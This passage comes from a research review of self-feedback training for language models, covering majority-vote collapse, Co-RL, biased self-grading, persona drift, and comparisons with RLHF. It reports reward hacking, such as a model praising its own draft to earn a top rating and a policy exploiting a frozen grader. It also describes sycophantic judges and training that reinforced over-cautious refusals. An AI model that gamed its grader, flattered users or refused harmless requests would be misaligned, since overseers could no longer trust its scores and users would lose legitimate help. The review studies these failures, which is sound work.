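*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models that share no parameters. Each model answers every question 12 times. Its majority answer becomes the label used to reward the other model, so neither model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer.

The mathematical analysis simplifies each question to one right and one wrong answer. Under ordinary majority voting, a model converges to the right answer if its initial probability of giving that answer is above 50%. When two models teach each other, both converge to the right answer if their initial probabilities add up to more than 100%. Suppose one model starts at 90% and the other at 20%. The second model would become certain of the wrong answer if it trained alone, but both models converge to the right answer if they teach each other.

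The same rule can also hurt the better model. If the two models start at 60% and 20%, both end up wrong, although the first would have succeeded alone. Agreement on a wrong answer is as stable as agreement on the right one, so the method depends on the models making different mistakes.

Yang and colleagues therefore paired models from different families. In their main Qwen and Llama pairs, exactly one model was right on 29% to 31% of problems before training, compared with 19% for two sets of answers from Qwen2.5-7B alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer on 1.8% of problems. For more variety, they had DeepSeek-R1 reword the training questions for one model in each pair.

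The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science after training on the harder MATH problems. The Co-RL figures are for the version with reworded questions, and the Co-rewarding figures are for the version with a slower copy.

| Model | Before | TTRL | Co-rewarding | Co-RL | GRPO with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
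| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL leads TTRL by only 0.8 to 3.4 points in the table. At the end of training, the two larger Co-RL models were about 22 points ahead of their TTRL versions on MATH-500. By then TTRL had collapsed or declined, while Co-RL remained stable.

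Training two models takes twice the computation, so Yang and colleagues also trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL and then let them vote together. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher with the same number of answers per question, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

#### Is this still self-feedback?

CoVerRL and the slowly updated copy in Co-rewarding count as self-feedback, because the judge is the model itself or an earlier state of it. Two separately trained copies of one starting model are a borderline case, because they soon differ but all their information about the answers comes from that model.

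When Llama supplies the labels for Qwen, it can pass on knowledge that Qwen lacks, because it is a separate model with different training data. Neither model is then learning from self-feedback, although the pair receives no answers from outside. DeepSeek-R1, which rewords the questions, is another outside influence. It doesn't grade anything, but it is a much stronger model, and its rewording could make a problem easier to understand.

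Co-RL's average accuracy rose as the method moved away from self-feedback, first by using models of different families and then by also rewording the questions. The models also agreed less often with each change. By the end of training, two models of the same family agreed on 79.8% of majority answers, models of different families on 68.4%, and models of different families with reworded questions on 60.4%. Co-RL is therefore better evidence for the value of independent judgement than for a model's ability to correct itself.

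### Using collapse as a diagnostic

He et al. couldn't always prevent collapse, but they propose using its timing to choose a starting model for RLVR. The surest way to compare candidates is to train them all with RLVR, but their test, Model Collapse Step, takes less compute. It trains each candidate on majority votes and records the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model that takes longer to collapse should also gain more from training with correct answers.

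They tested this on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They trained each with correct answers for one pass through the DAPO problems and measured its improvement on AIME 2024. Models that took longer to collapse generally improved more. Model Collapse Step predicted the improvement at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of a model's potential.

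To reduce the compute the test needs, He and colleagues used mini-batches of one, which speed up collapse but leave the ranking of the models roughly unchanged. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, 662 in total. With 32 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and up to 7,000 tokens per rollout, that comes to about 1.19 billion tokens. Training all seven with correct answers takes about 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many.

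Measuring the collapse step as He and colleagues define it requires correct answers, because reward accuracy compares the votes with an answer key. They say that the test needs none, but that is true only of the training. The seven results also form two widely separated groups, with three models failing within 22 steps and four lasting more than 110. The test can evidently separate weak candidates from strong ones, but seven models are too few to show that it can rank similar ones.

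### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that the choice of method affects when a model collapses, not whether it does. Newer methods reportedly produce gains that last until the end of training. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the training runs differ greatly in length.

| Training | Models | Length of run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, most stable settings (He and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 1,000 steps | Collapse |
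| Majority vote on 32 or 128 questions (He and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 600 steps | No collapse |
| SIF (Lu and colleagues) | 1.5 to 3 billion parameters | 115 steps | Slight decline after the peak |
| Co-RL (Yang and colleagues) | 3 to 8 billion parameters | Two passes, at most about 200 steps | No collapse |

The upper limit for Co-RL follows from the size of MATH, which has 12,500 problems in all, and the batch size of 128.

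In experiments by He and colleagues, ordinary majority voting with eight rollouts stayed stable for about 270 steps. The methods in the two newer studies lasted 115 or 200 steps, which doesn't prove that they are permanently stable. The step counts are not directly comparable, because both newer studies used a learning rate three times as high. The best evidence from these studies is that older methods failed under the same conditions while the new ones did not. This shows that the new methods delay collapse, but it doesn't rule out that they collapse later.

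The evidence also doesn't show that collapse is inevitable. He and colleagues' own runs include exceptions, such as the small datasets and the distilled DeepSeek model. Hwang and Hwang's analysis shows that a large enough bonus can keep one answer from taking over, however long training continues. But preventing concentration is easier than sustaining improvement, and their bonus lowered pass@1.

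He and colleagues found in two comparisons that larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. They suggest that larger models adapt faster to errors in the reward. If so, the remedies may work less well on larger models than they did in these tests, most of which used small models.

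Relying on Qwen is a further problem because Qwen models can improve even with random rewards. SIF raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.17 points but raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by only 1.49. The evidence for Co-RL is broader, since its two Llama models gained 3.0 and 5.2 points.

A decisive test would train several model families, including some much larger than 8 billion parameters, on the same questions with the same settings. Each run would continue for more than 1,000 steps and well past the point where ordinary majority voting collapses, and would be repeated with several random seeds. Researchers would choose the settings in advance and report results for the final model instead of the best saved version. They would also need comparison runs with correct answers and with random rewards, and would measure pass@k to detect lost abilities. Finally, they would report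 how many questions still produce different rewards within a group, because under GRPO the model stops learning once all the rollouts agree, and a run can stay level indefinitely for that reason alone.

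## Whose standards does a self-grading model enforce?

In mathematics, researchers can recognise collapse by a fall in accuracy, but they have no such check on how cautious, warm or opinionated an assistant should be. If self-training makes a model slightly more sentimental with every update, the model may also grade sentimental answers more highly, and the drift will not show up as a fall in accuracy.

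Rewarding a model based on its own ratings makes the kinds of output it rates highly more common. Some of these ratings follow criteria that a developer wrote into the grading prompt, while others reflect preferences nobody chose that the model picked up in pretraining.

### Preferences from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. One Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

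The Gemma-based and Llama-based models differed systematically. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens concerned relationships and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned individual achievement or freedom. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the token probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

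These leanings survived training on preference data, which pushes a reward model towards an external standard. A model that grades itself without such data lacks that correction. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Love" poses little danger.

### Sixty runs with a self-chosen reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model grade its own answers without giving it any criteria. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts. Most prompts were about the model itself, including questions about AI risk, welfare and introspection, and some were moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and rated each from 0 to 9, which became that answer's reward. In 30 runs, the follow-up question only asked for a rating. In the other 30, Zhong also told the model that it was in training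 and could use the chance to shape itself.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet they all ended somewhat differently. Some trained models claimed human-like feelings. Others declared love for the universe, sounded like Party loyalists or wrote strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while the trained versions identified themselves as various things, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. One model called its own answer a "complete and well-structured draft" and gave it "a full Band 10/10".

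Zhong rewarded the rating reply for giving a valid number, whether it was high or low. The ratings still changed the model a lot because each number determined the reward for the answer being rated. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers express strong feelings and get a 9, while the other 12 get an 8. The mean is 8.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives the emotional answers an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Emotional answers then become more common, even though the model rated them only one point higher.

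The model can therefore learn to write answers that lead to high ratings, without learning to inflate the ratings themselves. One direct way is to call the answer a perfect draft, because the model reads that claim just before it picks a rating. The same parameters produce the answers and the ratings, so training on the answers can change the ratings as a side effect.

The variety across runs suggests that chance decided much of the outcome. If the model had started with one settled set of preferences, training should have strengthened the same ones every time. Before training, the model named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies to the plain grading question, and 42 of those were 9s, so its ratings hardly distinguished between answers. A few chance samples early in a run could then have pushed it towards one character. This fits a view Anthropic has put forward, that a language model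 can play many characters and the assistant is one of them.

Vague rewards can have similar effects even when another model supplies them. In *What am I if not an AI*, the reward depended mainly on whether the trained model referred to itself as an AI, and it didn't specify a persona to adopt. Mistral adopted much the same persona in every run, usually a Catholic American from an immigrant family, while Llama's persona differed each time.

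Zhong describes the experiment as mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. The experiment used one very small model and prompts that invited the model to talk about itself, so the results may not apply to larger models or ordinary tasks. Many of the trained models also answered "Yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious or suffering hard to interpret, so Zhong also reported the results without those models. Runs with random numbers in place of the ratings would help show how much the ratings contributed, since random rewards can also change Qwen models considerably.

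### When a trait grows stronger

Training a model on its own text doesn't always strengthen its traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity, and then trained them repeatedly on text from the previous version. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

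With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly stayed level or faded. Amplification was also fragile. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when it was introduced with 24 examples but nearly vanished by the sixth round when it was introduced with 26. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. The trait reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest model, but it mostly didn't when each round started again from the original model. As the trait grew, answers also degenerated into short, repetitive sentences, which might alert a developer to the problem.

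This experiment used a fixed rule that newer answers win, not the model's own judgement. Still, its results suggest the risk is greatest when a model keeps training from its latest version and the preferences consistently push it in one direction. Self-Rewarding and Zhong's runs both continue from the latest version, while RLSF takes its preferences from a frozen model and trains once.

### Do models favour their own work?

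Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other sources. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing to some extent. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own text, as *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) recounts.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to correct for quality by using the scores of three other models as a standard, though those models may have biases of their own. It finds that an answer's style and the judge's post-training data both affect self-preference. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Yang, Hu and colleagues, *Quantifying and Mitigating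 Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a cue by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and after further controls they slightly favoured other models' selections. But they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

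When a model grades its own answers in GRPO, a general bonus for its own work cancels out because all the answers in a group come from that model. The bonus becomes a problem when the model compares its answers with those of people or other models, or when a developer treats its scores as a measure of quality.

A self-grading model's preference for some of its own answers over others does more harm. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. A judge that favours predictable text would reinforce the model's most typical answers, which is another form of sharpening.

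A self-grading model can also miss its own mistakes. A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that a model grades an answer by implicitly answering the question again and checking whether the two answers match, so it accepts a mistake that it makes both times. The Decoder reports that judges tend to favour models that make errors similar to their own.

### Length and generous grading

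Judges can also respond to how answers are presented. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study from Microsoft and Yonsei University that tested this with GPT-4o. The model reversed its choice 36.6% of the time when the length of answers was changed, and 39.4% of the time when they were rewritten as comprehensive lists.

Judges can favor either longer or shorter answers. Answers grew longer during Self-Rewarding, but in Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, a company's account of its own benchmark, the answers that judges chose were shorter on average in 17 of 22 tasks. These comparisons don't hold quality constant, so the shorter answers may have been better. The results still suggest that a fixed penalty on length would be the wrong correction for some tasks.

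Grades can also rise over the course of training. Wu and colleagues found that the Meta-Rewarding judge, which trained on comparisons of its own gradings, increasingly gave scores near the top of its five-point scale. If a meta-judge even slightly favours the more generous of two gradings, each round of training makes the judge more generous.

Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change which answer ranks higher, but scores can't rise past the top of the scale. Suppose two answers deserve a 3 and a 4 out of 5. If the judge's scores rise by one point, the answers get a 4 and a 5. If the scores rise by two points, both answers get a 5, and the method no longer has a preferred and a rejected answer to learn from, even though the rising average could look like progress.

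### The judge's character

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models with different trained characters evaluate the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a model family with a story's author didn't help a judge recognise the author's character.

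The shift in scores matters more for self-feedback than the weak favouritism. If a cheerful judge gives an extra point only to stories with happy endings, the policy learns to write happy endings. Checking whether the judge favours its own kind would miss this, because the judge would reward happy endings no matter who wrote them.

### RLSF's test for bias

Confidence rewards can also strengthen a model's existing behaviour, even though the model writes no verdict. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested for this with prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, such as refusing a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

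| Training data for RLSF | Preference for the trained model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 50.73% |
| CommonsenseQA | 51.82% |
| XSTest prompts | 63.24% |

Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude from the first two results that RLSF doesn't amplify bias when it trains on ordinary tasks. The results are reassuring but limited. A preference near 50% means that GPT-4o chose each model's answers about equally often, which could also happen if training made a model too cautious on some prompts and too permissive on others. The test also depends on GPT-4o's own preferences, and it doesn't cover other kinds of bias, such as stereotypes or political slant.

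The third result shows that training on confidence can change behaviour when the prompts concern behaviour. Van Niekerk and colleagues say the training reinforced the model's cautious tendencies, which they see as a possible gain in safety. But XSTest is designed to detect excessive caution, so the number of harmless requests the model refused would be more informative than GPT-4o's preference. The researchers also warn that repeated self-rewarding could make a model drift from what people intend and become confident but sycophantic. Their experiment couldn't test this because it ran only one round.

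### Can written principles anchor the grades?

The obvious way to fix a reward with no criteria is to write some down, as in Constitutional AI. People choose the standard, and anyone can read it, criticise it and propose changes. An outsider can also check a particular judgment against the principle behind it, which is impossible when the model gives only a number from 0 to 9.

The model still has to interpret the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by instructing it to be "just". Any interpretation will depend on culture, and probably on language and era.

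In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether answers to difficult requests complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document on how the company's models should behave. Each judge was given the full text. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

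The choice of judge strongly affected the results. Zhang and colleagues looked at requests on which five OpenAI models gave very different answers. All five models fell short of the specification on 9.7% of these requests by majority vote of the judges, and on 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough.

Even a single model can apply the same rule inconsistently. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) describes an answer that tells a parent melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the full set of 57 rules at once. Almost all such inconsistencies were in this lenient direction, and they became more common as the set of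 rules grew.

Constitutional AI avoids this problem by applying one principle per judgement, but this means training resolves conflicts between principles only on average, not within any single judgement.

Better instructions can make judge models somewhat more consistent, though consistent judges can still all be wrong. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a panel of five judge models disagreed less when the prompt specified how to interpret a rule, for example broadly or narrowly. Liao and colleagues made judges more consistent by clarifying the rules and by training the judge, but prompts for structured reasoning didn't reliably help.

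*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests adding human decisions on example cases from varied contexts and cultures to give the principles meaning, much as court rulings do for a statute. This would leave the principles less open to interpretation, but it would also bring back some of the human judgement that self-feedback was meant to replace.

A standard can also change while its wording stays the same. If the policy is its own judge, each update can change how it interprets a word like "harmful". A frozen copy used as the judge keeps its original interpretation, including any mistakes in it.

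### Auditing the judge

Having each saved version of the model grade the same answers can reveal a shifting standard. Since the answers are fixed, any consistent change in the scores must come from the judge. This test would expose growing generosity like that of the Meta-Rewarding judge, which is hard to distinguish from real improvement when the answers also change.

An auditor can test for known biases by changing one thing at a time, such as an answer's length, the name of its supposed author or the number of rules in the prompt. Preferences that nobody has thought to look for are harder to find. Christian and colleagues offer one approach, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible one-word answer. If the first model gives a word probability p and the second gives it q, the word's score is

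½ · (p + q) · log(q / p)

A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.63. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million increases by a much larger ratio, but it scores close to zero because both models would almost never use it. To test the formula, Christian and colleagues trained a Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, and the score identified those words better than the alternatives they tried. An auditor could use it to compare a model before and after self-training.

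A panel of different models can reveal where one judge is unusual. *EigenBench* (2025) has models judge one another against a written constitution and gives more weight to the judgements of models whose behaviour scores well. This assumes that a model that follows the constitution is also good at recognising when others do. If most of the panel share a bias, the weighting could strengthen it, so human judgements on at least some cases would still be useful.

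Audits should also cover several training runs. Zhong found that each trained model was largely consistent across questions, so an auditor who saw only one of them might have assumed its character was intended. Even if an audit shows that a model has become more cautious, as the RLSF model apparently did after training on XSTest, people still have to decide whether they wanted that.

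## How does self-feedback compare with human feedback?

Human feedback provides a standard from outside the model, but people disagree, and some answers are too long or too difficult for them to judge. There is little direct evidence of how the two compare, because most studies compare human raters with a separate AI judge rather than with the model's own rewards.

### The two pipelines, stage by stage

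In their survey, Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by what people must still supply during training. At level 0, people provide an answer or judgement for every training example. At level 1, a reward model, rubric or AI judge applies human criteria to many examples. At level 2, the reward comes from something other than human evaluation, such as the model's confidence or the outcome of a game. At level 3, models also generate their own tasks, and at level 4, the tasks, rewards and policy all develop together.

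RLHF covers levels 0 and 1, because people compare answers and a reward model trained on their judgements then scores new answers. Confidence and agreement rewards belong to level 2. The levels rank methods by how much continuing human work they need, so a higher level isn't necessarily better.

| | RLHF | Self-feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Where human preferences enter | Example answers, labelling instructions and thousands of comparisons | Pretraining text, earlier post-training, the choice of questions and any grading prompt |
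| What stays fixed during a run | The reward model, unless developers refit it | The grader if it is a frozen copy, otherwise nothing |
| Main cost | Human labelling | Computing extra answers or grades |
| How errors come to light | Disagreement among raters, new human comparisons | Labelled test questions, people reading the answers |

Human preferences influence a self-grading model only indirectly. If users dislike the result of RLHF, the developer can collect new human comparisons that target the problem. With self-feedback, the developer has to change the grading prompt or the starting model. Rewards based on confidence or agreement don't use a grading prompt, so the developer can change only the starting model.

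Model feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that comparing two summaries cost about $0.67 with a human labelling service and $0.06 with GPT-4, at 2023 prices. At those rates, the 92,000 comparisons in their summarisation dataset would cost about $62,000 from people and $5,500 from the model. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters or hiring experts. Confidence and agreement rewards are cheaper still, because GRPO already samples several answers to each question. But checking whether the model has collapsed still requires paying for labelled questions.

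Errors are also easier to notice in RLHF. A developer can show several people the same pair of answers and measure how often they disagree. The reward model stays fixed, so the developer can also compare scores from the start and end of a run. Neither check works well when the current policy grades itself, because its rollouts increasingly agree as it collapses and its score for the same answer can shift during training.

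### RLSF against RLHF

Van Niekerk and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons, testing RLSF against RLHF on two models. RLSF learns from answers ranked by the original model's confidence. For RLHF, they used URM, an existing reward model trained on preference labels. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | RLHF with URM | RLSF with PPO |
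|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.67 / 42.86 | 46.82 / 51.24 | 58.62 / 41.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.44 / 20.75 | 74.13 / 23.24 | 78.06 / 18.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.57 / 12.24 | 82.43 / 17.83 | 88.14 / 12.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.12 / 7.43 | 97.83 / 12.73 | 98.83 / 7.81 |

Models trained with RLSF were more accurate than those trained with RLHF in all four comparisons, by 11.8 points for Qwen on GSM8K and 5.7 points for Gemma. However, RLHF left both models less accurate than before training. On GSM8K, this decline accounts for more than half of RLSF's lead. For example, Qwen lost 6.9 points with RLHF and gained 5.0 with RLSF.

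The result doesn't show that self-feedback is better than human feedback, because the experiment changed both the source of the judgements and how closely they fitted the task. URM's developers designed it to predict preferences across many kinds of requests, while RLSF's reward models learned from arithmetic answers written by the model they would later train. A fairer test would have people compare the same answers that RLSF ranks by confidence, then train a reward model on each set of preferences in the same way.

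On human-labelled pairs of mathematical answers, URM picked the better answer 97% of the time, while RLSF's reward models did so 76% and 81% of the time. Evidently, a reward model can judge a fixed set of answers well and still work poorly for training a policy that writes different ones.

### Human raters against AI judges

Lee and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, though in most of their experiments the judge was much larger than the policy. They trained PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small version of a 2023 Google model, to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless answers in conversation. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human comparisons and another on PaLM 2 L's judgments of the same pairs. Human raters then compared the trained policies with each other and with the starting model.

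| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a judge of the policy's size, preferred to the starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring by a judge of that size, preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

RLAIF and RLHF did about equally well on both tasks. For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately and found 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after RLHF and 88% after RLAIF. Both methods made summaries longer, which can sway raters. A statistical correction for length lowered the summary win rates to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF.

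Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 L as a judge only on pairs of summaries where the human rater had a strong preference. It agreed with the rater on 78% of them. Earlier work had put agreement among people at 73% to 77%, but the pairs Lee and colleagues used were probably easier to judge.

These results don't show that a model can judge itself, because PaLM 2 L could recognise things the policy couldn't. The test with PaLM 2 XS, a judge the same size as the policy, comes closer to showing this. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and when the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, it chose the same position 56% of the time. They averaged its judgments over both orders, and raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time.

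With direct scoring, the judge rates each new answer during training, so no reward model is needed. The judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward depends on the weighted average. If it gives 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 7.9. For helpfulness, the judge was a frozen copy of the model from which the policy started, so this was self-feedback. Raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time, about the same as RLHF's 64%, but the two weren't compared directly.

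The PaLM 2 judges were trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the result is more informative than a similar one with a current chat model, whose judgments may reflect earlier RLHF.

Better labels didn't always produce more accurate reward models. Lee and colleagues tried two grading prompts, whose labels agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. The reward model trained on the second prompt's labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences (74.2% against 77.9%), but its policy won 59% of direct comparisons with the other policy. As with URM, accuracy on a fixed test did not predict which reward model would train the better policy.

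*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) has a model write its own prompts, produce two answers to each and choose the better one. Unlike Self-Rewarding, it uses no human-labelled examples to get started. The paper reports substantial gains over the starting model on chat benchmarks, but that is easier than outperforming RLHF.

### Problems with human feedback

Disagreement among raters limits what a reward model can learn. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to choose between pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

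Wu also tested how firmly people held their preferences. After some choices, participants had to explain why they preferred the answer they had picked, but the page showed the rejected answer in its place. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some defended the rejected answer using details found only in it. This suggests that many preferences are weak and could change with the wording or layout of the task. It doesn't mean that most labels are wrong, since ordinary labelling sites don't swap answers.

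Bad labels can also be hard to detect. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels at random before fitting a reward model, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Flipping half of the labels removed all the information, and using the reward model to choose among answers worked no better than choosing at random. But the scores it gave the chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates increased. Reward can therefore rise without any real improvement with human labels too.

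#### Narrow majorities

Even accurate labels can be misleading when people have different tastes. Wu cites research in which raters' preferences differed for systematic reasons in more than 30% of examples.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer to a detailed one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the brief answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If both answers start out equally likely and the KL coefficient is 0.05, the best policy makes the brief answer about 3,300 times as likely as the detailed one. RLHF can thus turn a narrow majority among people into near certainty, much as an agreement reward does with a narrow majority among the model's own samples.

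#### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, which training then makes more common. Wu cites work showing that RLHF can amplify sycophancy in this way.

AI judges have a similar weakness. Wu had language models choose between two answers and then used social pressure to get them to switch. Half of the 13 models in the main analysis switched at least 91.4% of the time. A self-grading model doesn't normally face an insistent user during training, but its answers can contain claims about how good they are, as they did in Zhong's experiment.

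#### Calibration

RLHF can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Van Niekerk and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4. In their own experiments, RLHF raised ECE in all four comparisons. Part of the increase came from underconfidence, since Gemma's ECE on MultiArith rose to 12.73 even though it answered 97.83% of questions correctly.

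### Overoptimisation and collapse

Training too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes the policy worse, an effect called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then trained policies against the smaller models while tracking the policies' gold scores.

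The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20. By a divergence of about 148, the whole gain has disappeared.

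More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. DPO removes the separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

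#### How much do more comparisons help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, it grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. More comparisons don't help a policy that has to stay close to its starting point, and moving further away doesn't help if there are too few comparisons to guide it. The safe distance therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The formula closely matched experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons.

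In the full formula, the possible gain is zero when there are no comparisons. This doesn't rule out self-feedback, because the analysis assumes the starting policy has no information about which answers are better, and a pretrained model usually has some.

#### When the grader changes too

In both overoptimisation and collapse, the measured reward rises while true performance falls. But with a frozen reward model, the errors exist before training starts, and the policy has to find them. When the policy grades itself, training can also create new errors, such as answering 1 to every question.

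The decline can also be more abrupt with self-feedback. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves that let them predict results for reward models of different sizes, but in the Intuitor run that Lu and colleagues studied, accuracy fell from 73% to zero within 50 steps. Policy size may also have a different effect. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies were no more prone to overoptimisation, whereas He and colleagues found in two comparisons that larger models collapsed sooner under self-feedback.

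Freezing the grader isn't always safer. A frozen reward model becomes outdated as the policy's answers change, and a policy trained with Intuitor learned to exploit a grader that was a frozen copy of its starting model. In RLHF, developers can update the reward model with human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. A self-grader updated with its own judgements lacks this outside correction.

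### Mixed pipelines

Developers can combine several sources of reward. Constitutional AI combined human comparisons about helpfulness with AI comparisons about harmlessness, and Kimi K2 used checkable rewards for some tasks and self-critique for others. Yang and colleagues describe several other combinations. For Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance used a model to compare answers with a reference and give partial credit where an exact match would be too strict. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, talked with a simulated patient during training and learned from rubrics that another model wrote for the conversation.

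Training called "RLHF" no longer always involves people judging the answers of the model being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses the term for training against an existing public reward model. It takes prompts from a human preference dataset but doesn't train the policy on the dataset's labels or collect new ones. Preferences still influence training through the reward model, but others gathered them earlier, about other models' answers.

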